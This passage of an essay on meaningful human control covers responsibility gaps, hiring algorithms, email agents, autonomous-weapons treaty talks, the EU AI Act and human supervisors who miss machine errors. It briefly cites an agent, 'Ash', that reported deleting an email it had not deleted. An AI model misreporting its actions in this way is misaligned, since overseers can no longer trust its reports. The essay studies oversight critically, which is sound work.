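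The policy is only an illustration, and others could give drivers more freedom, but it shows a difficulty with the ordering. Suppose a driver wants to pull over because her child is choking, and a city rule forbids stopping there during rush hour. The rule is more distant from the action than her intention is, so it seems the car should drive on. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could answer that saving a life is a more general aim than keeping traffic moving, and therefore takes priority. That gives the right result here, but we cannot tell how much a reason matters from how far it is from an action, so somebody still has to decide how much it matters.

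### What an engineer would check

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose four properties that are easier to design for than tracking and tracing. One of their examples is a program that screens job applicants' recorded video answers. It scores their facial expressions, words and tone of voice for traits such as conscientiousness, having learned from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. Anyone who scores below the employer's threshold is eliminated, and neither the applicant nor the employer gets an explanation.

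| Property | What an engineer could check in the hiring program |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations and stays within it | Has the employer written down which applicants the program may assess and what it must not hold against them? Does it pass other cases to a person? |
| People and the program represent the situation in appropriate and compatible ways | Does a high score for conscientiousness mean what recruiters think it means? |
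| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Can the recruiter who approves the list see why someone failed, and overrule the program? |
| Explicit links connect the program's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Does each rejection lead back to whoever set the threshold, and do they know they may have to answer for it? |

The first property adapts an idea from the car industry, where manufacturers specify the roads and conditions in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system *ought* to do, because people can use a tool in ways they shouldn't, such as hitting someone with a hammer.

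The hiring program does badly on these checks. The employer hopes to make its staff more diverse, but the program learned what a good applicant looks like from the staff it already has. It may therefore work against the employer's aim, which would be a failure of tracking. The recruiters would also have trouble noticing, because they never see how the program scores applicants.

### An agent that answers the email

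The theory is harder to apply to language-model agents, because they take many small actions that may each look harmless. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the head of a research group who lets an agent handle her email. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. She cannot approve every action without losing the benefit of having an agent. Over one week it has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She cares about mentoring and would object if she saw the pattern. The agent has respected her nearer reasons but failed to track her more distant reason to make time for students.

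Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda states the agent's purposes, the limits of what it may do, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. A manager briefs a new employee in a similar way, but the employee also learns a lot from training and talking to colleagues. The agent may not, so she has to write down more of what matters to her.

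This approach also suggests a way to measure tracking. She could run the agent on the same 200 meeting requests with and without the line about mentoring, several times each because its answers vary by chance. If it declines as many students either way, it is not tracking that line. If it declines fewer with the line, it may still only be reacting to the word "student", as the other program reacted to snow. She could test that by including a request from a doctoral student who signs as a research assistant. This is a real worry because Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models handle tidy ethical examples well but struggle to identify what matters morally in messier material.

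Inspection also requires trustworthy records. An agent like Ash, which reported deleting an email that was still in the mailbox, would mislead the person inspecting its work. Baum and colleagues leave open whether current agents can meet their conditions, but they think people should wait to use high-risk agents until those agents can.

Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, again applies the theory to cars. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts both tracking and tracing to scientific research. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies tracing to philosophers who write with a language model, where the test is whether the author understood the result and endorses it as their own. The author keeps records of individual decisions so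 that others can check this.

### Control without an operator

If the theory is right, a system can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is operating it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubted that the weapons of 2018 could track the relevant reasons in unpredictable surroundings. They point out that engineers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter.

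Having a person make every decision does not guarantee meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has little control over it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a less obvious case in which a manager called Herbert makes the final hiring decisions at a company. An accredited program advises him to reject an applicant called April, and he does. The program is biased against Black women, but it gives no explanations, and Herbert has good reason to think it is unbiased. He could have hired April, but he did not know that he was discriminating against her. Someone who built or accredited the program may be to blame, but Herbert did not have meaningful control just because he made the final decision.

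This weakens the case for tools. A tool-like system in the narrow sense will usually be under meaningful human control, because an identified person directs and understands it. But other systems can also meet both conditions if their designers and lawmakers have supplied the relevant reasons in advance and somebody understands how they work. The definitions do not mention the ability to stop a system. Engineers could therefore give a system more machine autonomy without giving up the control that matters for responsibility.

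Whether that remedy is easier depends on how well engineers can make systems track reasons. Where they cannot, the easiest solution may be to limit what the system does, as the separate lanes do. An engineer who follows the theory may therefore build something similar to what someone who favours designing AI as tools would recommend.

### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons count when people disagree, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral question. In their example, a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot obey the laws of war. They think the weapon is under meaningful control because it tracks the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. The commander is clearly culpable. But if bad reasons can count, one could also say that Nadia's faulty car tracks Erik's wish to meet a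 deadline. Whether tracking fails then depends on whether we consider Nadia's reasons or Erik's.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, would count only normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action. They differ from motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act. If you take an umbrella because you wrongly believe it will rain, you have a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that Fischer and Ravizza must mean normative reasons. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on their own strong desires but lacks control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

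Kozlovski objects that this could make machines intrusive. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has very good reasons not to go, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse to take him. Veluwenkamp could reply that respect for people's choices is a normative reason too. That seems right, but engineers would then need to know how much weight to give it.

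Sometimes even complete knowledge of the reasons would not settle what to do. Kozlovski's examples include choosing between careers in law and music, and deciding which of two patients should get an organ. In such cases, it may be that neither option is better and that they are not exactly equal. A system could recognise every relevant reason and still have to pick one patient. If the doctor asks why, "she is younger" is a poor answer when other reasons favoured the other patient just as strongly. One possible solution is to let the system make no recommendation in these cases. Another is for the hospital to adopt a rule in advance, so that somebody can at least explain and defend the choice of rule.

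Veluwenkamp also doubts that tracking can show who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they apply to everyone alike. If preventing a crash would avoid suffering, that is as much a reason for the car's designer as for its driver. We therefore cannot infer which of them is responsible for a crash from the fact that the car tracks this reason. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone settle who is responsible, and to use tracking to assess whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts.

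Baum and colleagues reply that roles connect reasons to particular people. The duty to mentor students belongs to the research leader because she supervises them, so an agent that follows her agenda is tracking *her* reasons. This works well for a personal assistant but less well for Nadia's car, because she and Erik both have a duty to protect other road users, and we still have to ask what each of them knew and could have done. Even in the email case, it helps that the research leader wrote the agenda and is expected to check the results, which has more to do with tracing than with tracking.

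### Naming someone and blaming someone

Kozlovski argues that a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition just by appointing a "responsible person" for each system. The person needs suitable training, and the system must make it feasible for them to act on their responsibility. After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, for example, simply declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not have been enough.

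The original wording of the condition does not quite guarantee this. Suppose the manufacturer hires someone to study Nadia's car and sign a statement accepting blame for it, but gives them no power to change the car or delay its release. This person understands the car and knows that others will react to them, so they seem to meet both parts of the definition. Blaming them for a crash would still be unfair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more than this, because they say tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make this requirement explicit in their third property, which matches responsibility to ability and authority.

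Even with that addition, meaningful control is not enough for blame. In the first version of Nadia's car, Erik understands the car, has taken every reasonable precaution and can delay its release. If it still injures someone in a freak accident, he may owe the victim an explanation, but he has done nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues accept a similar result for agents. In their account, the research leader is accountable for her agenda, meaning she has to answer for it, even if she is not culpable.

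Meaningful control is also not necessary for blame. When Erik releases a car that he knows cannot detect white lorries, tracking fails and he is clearly to blame. The more carefully people build a system to track the right reasons, the less likely it is that anyone will deserve blame for the harms that remain. This kind of control will therefore not satisfy someone who wants a culprit for every harm.

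Meaningful human control has purposes besides finding someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend it for all four of their gaps, including the lack of explanations and the neglect of duties to prevent harm. Veluwenkamp argues that people would need it even if there were no responsibility gaps, to make sure that the *right* person has the control that responsibility requires. Baum and colleagues prefer to think of the task as closing a control gap by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable. Nadia would presumably rather have a car that stops for lorries than be able to blame an engineer when it doesn't, so even someone who rejects premise (4) has a reason to care about tracking.

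## Human control in weapons rules and AI law

Campaigners and diplomats were calling for meaningful human control before philosophers explained it in terms of tracking and tracing. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase to arms control. Its vagueness probably helped it spread, since governments could support it without agreeing on what a commander would have to do. In September 2026 Nigeria's defence minister was still calling for rules that "preserve meaningful human control", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.

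Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol twenty kilometres of road for six hours and destroy any armoured vehicles it finds. On the weakest reading of "meaningful human control", the officer has enough control if they know roughly what the drone will do and decide to launch it. A stronger reading would also require them to limit where and when the drone attacks, and to be able to call it back. On the strongest reading, they have to approve every target.

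If the drone destroys a school bus in the fourth hour, these readings raise different questions about blame. An officer who approved the target has to explain why they mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle, while one who only launched the drone has to explain why they thought the risk was acceptable. Only the strongest reading comes close to requiring a tool-like system, and even then the officer may be relying on what the drone's software shows them.

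### Judgment, control and permitted targets

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is easier to provide than control. An officer who studies a drone's test results, considers how much civilian traffic uses the road where it will operate and then launches it has exercised judgment, even if they can do nothing about the drone afterwards. The phrase alone does not require the officer to choose each target or be able to stop an attack, and "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment a given weapon calls for, so the wording allows a good deal of machine autonomy.

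The current directive, from 2023, provides for human judgment in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires compliance with the laws of war and relevant treaties, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Requiring human judgment helps with accountability, because somebody must be able to explain the decision to use the weapon. Compliance with the laws of war protects civilians whether or not anyone can be blamed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the department's definitions over replacing them.

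The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but its proposals are more specific. In a working paper on a possible treaty, the ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would limit the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. This would allow tanks as targets but exclude, for example, a farmhouse that soldiers are firing from, because it is a military objective only while they are using it.

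Under these proposals, the officer's drone could attack tanks without human approval, but not foot soldiers or the farmhouse, however good its record.

The main reason for limiting targets is to comply with the laws of war, since a machine is less likely to attack unlawfully if a target's status does not depend on what people are doing there. The limit also helps with the epistemic condition, because the officer can foresee more of what the drone might attack. Letting a driverless car use only lanes that cyclists cannot enter follows the same approach. The drone's scope is limited, but it is not a tool in the narrow sense, because nobody directs each attack.

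The ban on targeting people is harder to justify by accountability alone. An army could name an officer to answer for every death, which would partly meet Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible, but the ban would still apply. The ban fits better with the view that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies. The UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo XIV made a similar appeal before the November conference, according to Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026). For attacks on people, the Red Cross position therefore does require something close to a tool, at least in choosing the target.

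In September 2025, UN delegates debated a phrase that combines the two ideas, "context-appropriate human judgment and control" (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). Adding "control" is an improvement for anyone who wants the officer to be able to influence the drone after launch. But "context-appropriate", like "appropriate" in the American directive, leaves open what counts as appropriate. An army that thinks six unsupervised hours are appropriate on a desert road may think the same about a road through a village.

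### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The UN discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering. Its five protocols each deal with a type of weapon, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's member states asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The states left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

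The experts adopted their report in early September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because this description covers what a system can do, a gun that normally waits for a soldier's approval but also has an automatic mode would seem to count, even if the soldier never uses that mode.

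The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, does not have the words about loss of life in the corresponding place. It goes straight from engaging a target to the lack of human intervention. The change could matter for weapons designed to destroy equipment. A government might argue that the definition excludes a drone built to attack unoccupied radar stations, although such a drone could usually also kill people repairing a station.

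Earlier drafts also required the components to be "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old, but the article questions this because components can operate together much more loosely. In a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, one sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. Some of these sensors might then need the legal review that international law requires for new weapons.

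This also makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose the officer's drone takes its data from whichever of thirty roadside sensors has the best view. The officer has seen tests with ten of them. One of the others, which an allied army installed to count traffic, tends to mistake buses for armoured vehicles. The tracing condition requires somebody to understand what the system can do, and it is unclear who that could be here, because no one decided that this sensor and this drone would form a weapon. However, whoever decided to connect the drone to sensors nobody had tested with it may well have been negligent.

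### What the US and Russia removed

American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed in the last stage of the September talks, according to the Washington Post, which saw documents and spoke to three people familiar with the talks. InternetUA describes about fifteen hours of edits in a closed session, without cameras or civil society observers. The American and Russian delegations each had around ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Another summary, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), also says that a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI was removed.

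| Removed provision | What it could have given a commander | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Systems operate predictably | Knowledge of what the weapon is likely to do | Safety, and the epistemic condition for blame |
| Systems operate reliably | Reason to expect that the weapon will do what they ordered | Safety and the laws of war |
| People review targets that AI identifies before a strike | A decision about each target, and a chance to stop a mistaken attack | Accountability and the laws of war |
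| Users take ethical considerations into account | A reason to hold back even when an attack is lawful | Dignity and humanity |

The first two would have allowed a supervised system, or even an unsupervised one that had passed enough tests. The review of targets comes closest to requiring that AI be designed as a tool. It would have ruled out the officer's patrol unless somebody checked each vehicle before the drone attacked.

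Such a review can be a lot of work. According to the same investigation, the American military used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify almost a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Five officers sharing the work around the clock would have about seven minutes for each target, and fifty would have over an hour. An army with enough reviewers could therefore meet the requirement at this speed, but a rule that merely requires "review" would not guarantee that the army provides them.

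If a person approves each of those strikes, the chatbot and the missiles arguably do not form an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, because a human operator intervenes. They can still lead to the kind of mistake described earlier, where a pilot bombs surrendering soldiers because the display shows an attacking column. A definition based on human intervention can leave out systems in which the machine supplies nearly all the information and a person gives final approval.

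The US opposed these provisions even though several resemble parts of its own 2023 directive. A government can revise its own policy whenever it likes, as the Trump administration was already doing, but it needs other countries' agreement to change an international text. So even a government that thinks such rules are good would have a reason to keep them in domestic policy.

Removing a provision does not excuse a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon near civilians. They may still be reckless, and the laws of war still apply. It does make their fault harder to establish. If an agreed text required predictability, a prosecutor could point to it as evidence of what a careful officer should have checked. Without it, the officer has more room to argue that nobody had settled how predictable such a weapon should be. (The experts' text is not itself binding, so this effect would have been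 modest.)

The ICRC (2026) had warned governments in August not to weaken the definition, which it called "workable and principled", and defended the draft's prohibitions. After the talks, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the US, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The conference of November 2026

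The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

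The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. It put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the experts have finished. The convention works by consensus, and the legal news service JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the US and Russia.

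Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording of the proposal changed through the last night. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts of the proposal for a protocol in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon the plan was a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was. The plan then became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption in favour of a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced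 "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and this account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But JURIST describes the same result, and the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward" while accepting that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

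The US preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that this law was not designed for automated targeting.

Bombing soldiers who are surrendering is already unlawful, so no new treaty is needed to prohibit what Sparrow's aircraft does. But existing law works largely by punishing people for decisions they made, and nobody decided to bomb those soldiers. A treaty could place duties on those who test the aircraft, choose where it may fly and send it out. If they neglected those duties, a court could find them at fault without showing that anyone intended the bombing. If they fulfilled every duty and the aircraft still bombed the soldiers, the treaty would leave nobody to blame, and the case for it would have to rest on the hope that such bombings become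 rarer.

Stop Killer Robots headlined its count from the conference *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST described those states slightly more cautiously, as supporting *or being open to* negotiating one. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument since its monitoring began, but by early September only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of those, 70 belong to the convention, a majority of its members. At the end of October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls. Any one member of the convention can block a decision, so these majorities have little effect there.

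The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Løvold concludes that governments that want such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. That would free them from the veto, but a treaty without the US and Russia would not bind two of the main armies it is meant to restrain.

A treaty made elsewhere would still need careful wording. A rule requiring only that humans always be involved in military decisions made with AI would not specify what those humans must know, or whether they must be able to stop an attack. The officer who launches the drone would satisfy it, and so would a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The rule might still have some value for accountability, because a government that accepted it would find it harder to blame a mistaken strike on a machine.

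### Oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight and matters both to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, which use them. Oversight differs from direction because a person who oversees a system lets it do the work and watches for problems. A rule of this kind therefore requires a supervised system, but not a tool in the narrow sense.

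The program that screens recorded job interviews shows why such a rule has to involve both groups. The provider, which never meets the applicants, knows how the program calculates its scores. The employer knows what the job requires but can see why an applicant scored low only if the provider built the program to show the reasons.

The employer can also make good design useless. Suppose the program displays its reasons clearly, but the employer gives one recruiter 400 rejections to check in four hours, which leaves 36 seconds for each. If the recruiter misses a biased rejection, whoever set the workload is mostly at fault. If the recruiter had half an hour for each file, clear reasons and the authority to overrule the program, it would be much fairer to blame them for approving a plainly wrong rejection.

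Oversight can catch a mistaken rejection before it harms anyone, which is valuable even if nobody asks who was responsible. It can also help with accountability, because a recruiter who has seen the program's reasons can give them to the applicant. It does less to guarantee culpability, because a careful recruiter may have good reason to trust a biased program, as Herbert did with the one that was biased against April. Whether April could get compensation depends more on discrimination and liability law than on who oversaw the program.

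## Whether human supervisors have the control they are blamed for

A rule can put a person in charge of a machine and give them a duty to catch its mistakes. Whether the person can catch those mistakes depends on how people behave when they monitor machines. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied this for decades, often with discouraging results. Their findings matter for premise (5) because a system can look like a tool on paper, with a named supervisor and a stop button, while the supervisor has too little control or foresight to deserve blame for what the system does.

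### Bias, attention and skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. It is hard to measure, because a doctor who agrees with a program's wrong answer might have given the same answer without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes one solution, which is to count "negative consultations", cases where someone first gets the answer right alone, then switches to the program's wrong answer. Some evidence suggests that less experienced doctors are more likely to revise a diagnosis when a program disagrees with them. Studies conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

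A supervisor can also stop paying attention. In its report on the Uber crash in Tempe, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said research consistently shows that people who monitor automated systems are "very poor at this task". They are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so supervisors tend to pay less attention to more reliable machines.

Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisor catches 80 failures. Engineers then improve the machine so that it fails only 10 times a year, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees a failure, catches 2. The public is safer, because uncaught failures have fallen from 20 to 8 a year. But the supervisor's chance of catching any given failure has fallen from 80% to 20%. It is now less fair to blame them for missing one, unless they could have stayed more alert, which the research suggests few people can do.

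Supervisors also lose skill when a machine does the work. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Every pilot learns to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, and the plane was high enough for this to work, but the crew did not manage it, and 228 people died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and loss of skill may have been a main reason for their mistake.

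The plane's design made matters worse. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

### What people miss when they supervise agents

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies can therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which cites Green's review, examines the European Union's attempt to reduce automation bias through Article 14 of its AI Act. Green focused mainly on programs that give an official a score or a recommendation. Later experiments have looked at people who supervise agents, which carry out whole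 tasks.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent while sensors recorded their gaze and heart activity. Each participant received some correct code, some code with a defect that made it fail the project's automatic checks, and some code with a silent defect, which the checks did not detect.

Participants readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed the silent ones and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, while others had such evidence and misread it. If a program for calculating ages went wrong only for people born on 29 February, for example, testing it on a few ordinary birthdays would feel careful but would not reveal the defect.

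The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked an AI system's work at first, then left it to run once it seemed to be doing well. Another said "my coding skills are getting rusty". A third pointed out that a long exchange with an agent can consist mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever did not work. A record that someone approved every step is therefore weak evidence that they had control, but an employer could easily use it to blame them.

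*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments. In each, a person worked with a lead AI agent and several other agents, and the researchers recorded who introduced each error and who caught it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections where the human caught someone else's error | 18% | 8% | 18% |
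| Corrections where the lead agent caught someone else's error | 18% | 25% | 22% |
| Share of the other agents' errors that the human detected | 12% | 12% | 26% |

The lead agent introduced about half of all errors (45–61%) and caught many of its own. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The human also made mistakes, mostly slips. In the third experiment, the human said that nobody had collected any data yet, and the lead agent used the files on disk to correct them.

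These figures cannot include errors that nobody noticed, so they do not show how reliable the team was. They do suggest that a human adds a useful check without controlling everything that happens. If a supervisor detects about one in eight of the agents' errors, it would be odd to blame the supervisor for every error that gets through.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish thinks that people often blame supervisors who had little control over an automated system, and calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the supervisor can take the blame when the system fails, which protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

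One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which newspapers attributed to human error. The operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

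Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, after displaying a message that it had not delivered the dose. The technician could learn that this was false only from patients who felt pain, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem more likely to be blamed unfairly when an accident is sudden and well publicised, and when they could see that something was wrong but could not tell what.

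A crumple zone is different from a responsibility gap. Blaming the operator covers up a gap if nobody was at fault, but if the designers or managers were at fault, there is no gap, and blaming the operator alone lets them escape blame. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but two driving cases show how well the idea applies in court.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez was looking down until about one second before the impact.

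Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash, since the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a different phone. Uber had trained her for three weeks and forbidden drivers to use phones.

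But Uber had made such a lapse both more likely and more dangerous. In the autumn of 2017 it went from two people in each car to one so that it could run more cars. It had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Its own software waited one second after detecting an emergency before it would brake hard, partly to give the driver time to take over, and then would not brake hard if the crash was already unavoidable. Uber seldom looked at the videos from the cameras pointing at its drivers, but it had still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to expect that drivers might stop watching the road.

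Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency.

Elish's idea therefore only partly fits. Vasquez had enough control to be culpable, so she was not an innocent operator taking the blame for a machine. But she took all of the criminal blame for a death to which her employer's decisions had also contributed. She would have been a much clearer example of a crumple zone if she had never touched a phone and her mind had simply wandered for five seconds after 73 trips along the same route. At 45 miles an hour, the car would have travelled about 100 metres in those five seconds,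 and hardly anyone could do that job without such lapses.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

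The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also said that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the car could do. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that he was pressing the accelerator and so overriding the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also warns that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for nonexistent ones and cause a collision behind it.

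McGee is a poor example of a crumple zone, because he could have stopped the car just by looking up and braking. Tesla's share of the blame depends largely on whether he would have searched for his phone while driving an ordinary car. If he would have, it is hard to see why Tesla should bear a third of the blame. But if Autopilot's name and its weak checks on attention encouraged him to take his eyes off the road, Tesla contributed to the crash in a way it could have foreseen, even if no available feature would have stopped the car in time.

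Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the damages against Tesla were about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Compensation can require only liability, but the punitive award implies that the company was seriously culpable. Tesla had denied showing "reckless disregard for human life".

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if the court based it on the compensation Tesla has to pay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists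 the appeal as pending.

The jury did not put all the blame on the driver, McGee, but this was easier because the victims were other people. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had died, his family had sued and the jury had divided fault the same way, Tesla would have paid nothing for the same defects in most US states, because a plaintiff who is mainly at fault cannot recover damages there.

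### Speed and competition

Vasquez and McGee at least had time to act, but Sparrow expects that people supervising weapons eventually will not have enough. When he asked the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project whether a human would approve every decision to use lethal force, the manager was quick to say yes. Sparrow thinks such promises will be hard to keep. Air combat especially may come to require decisions faster than a person can make them. An enemy will also try to jam the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor early in a battle. And once one country has weapons that work without supervision, its rivals' supervised weapons will be at a disadvantage, so every country will have a strong reason to drop supervision.

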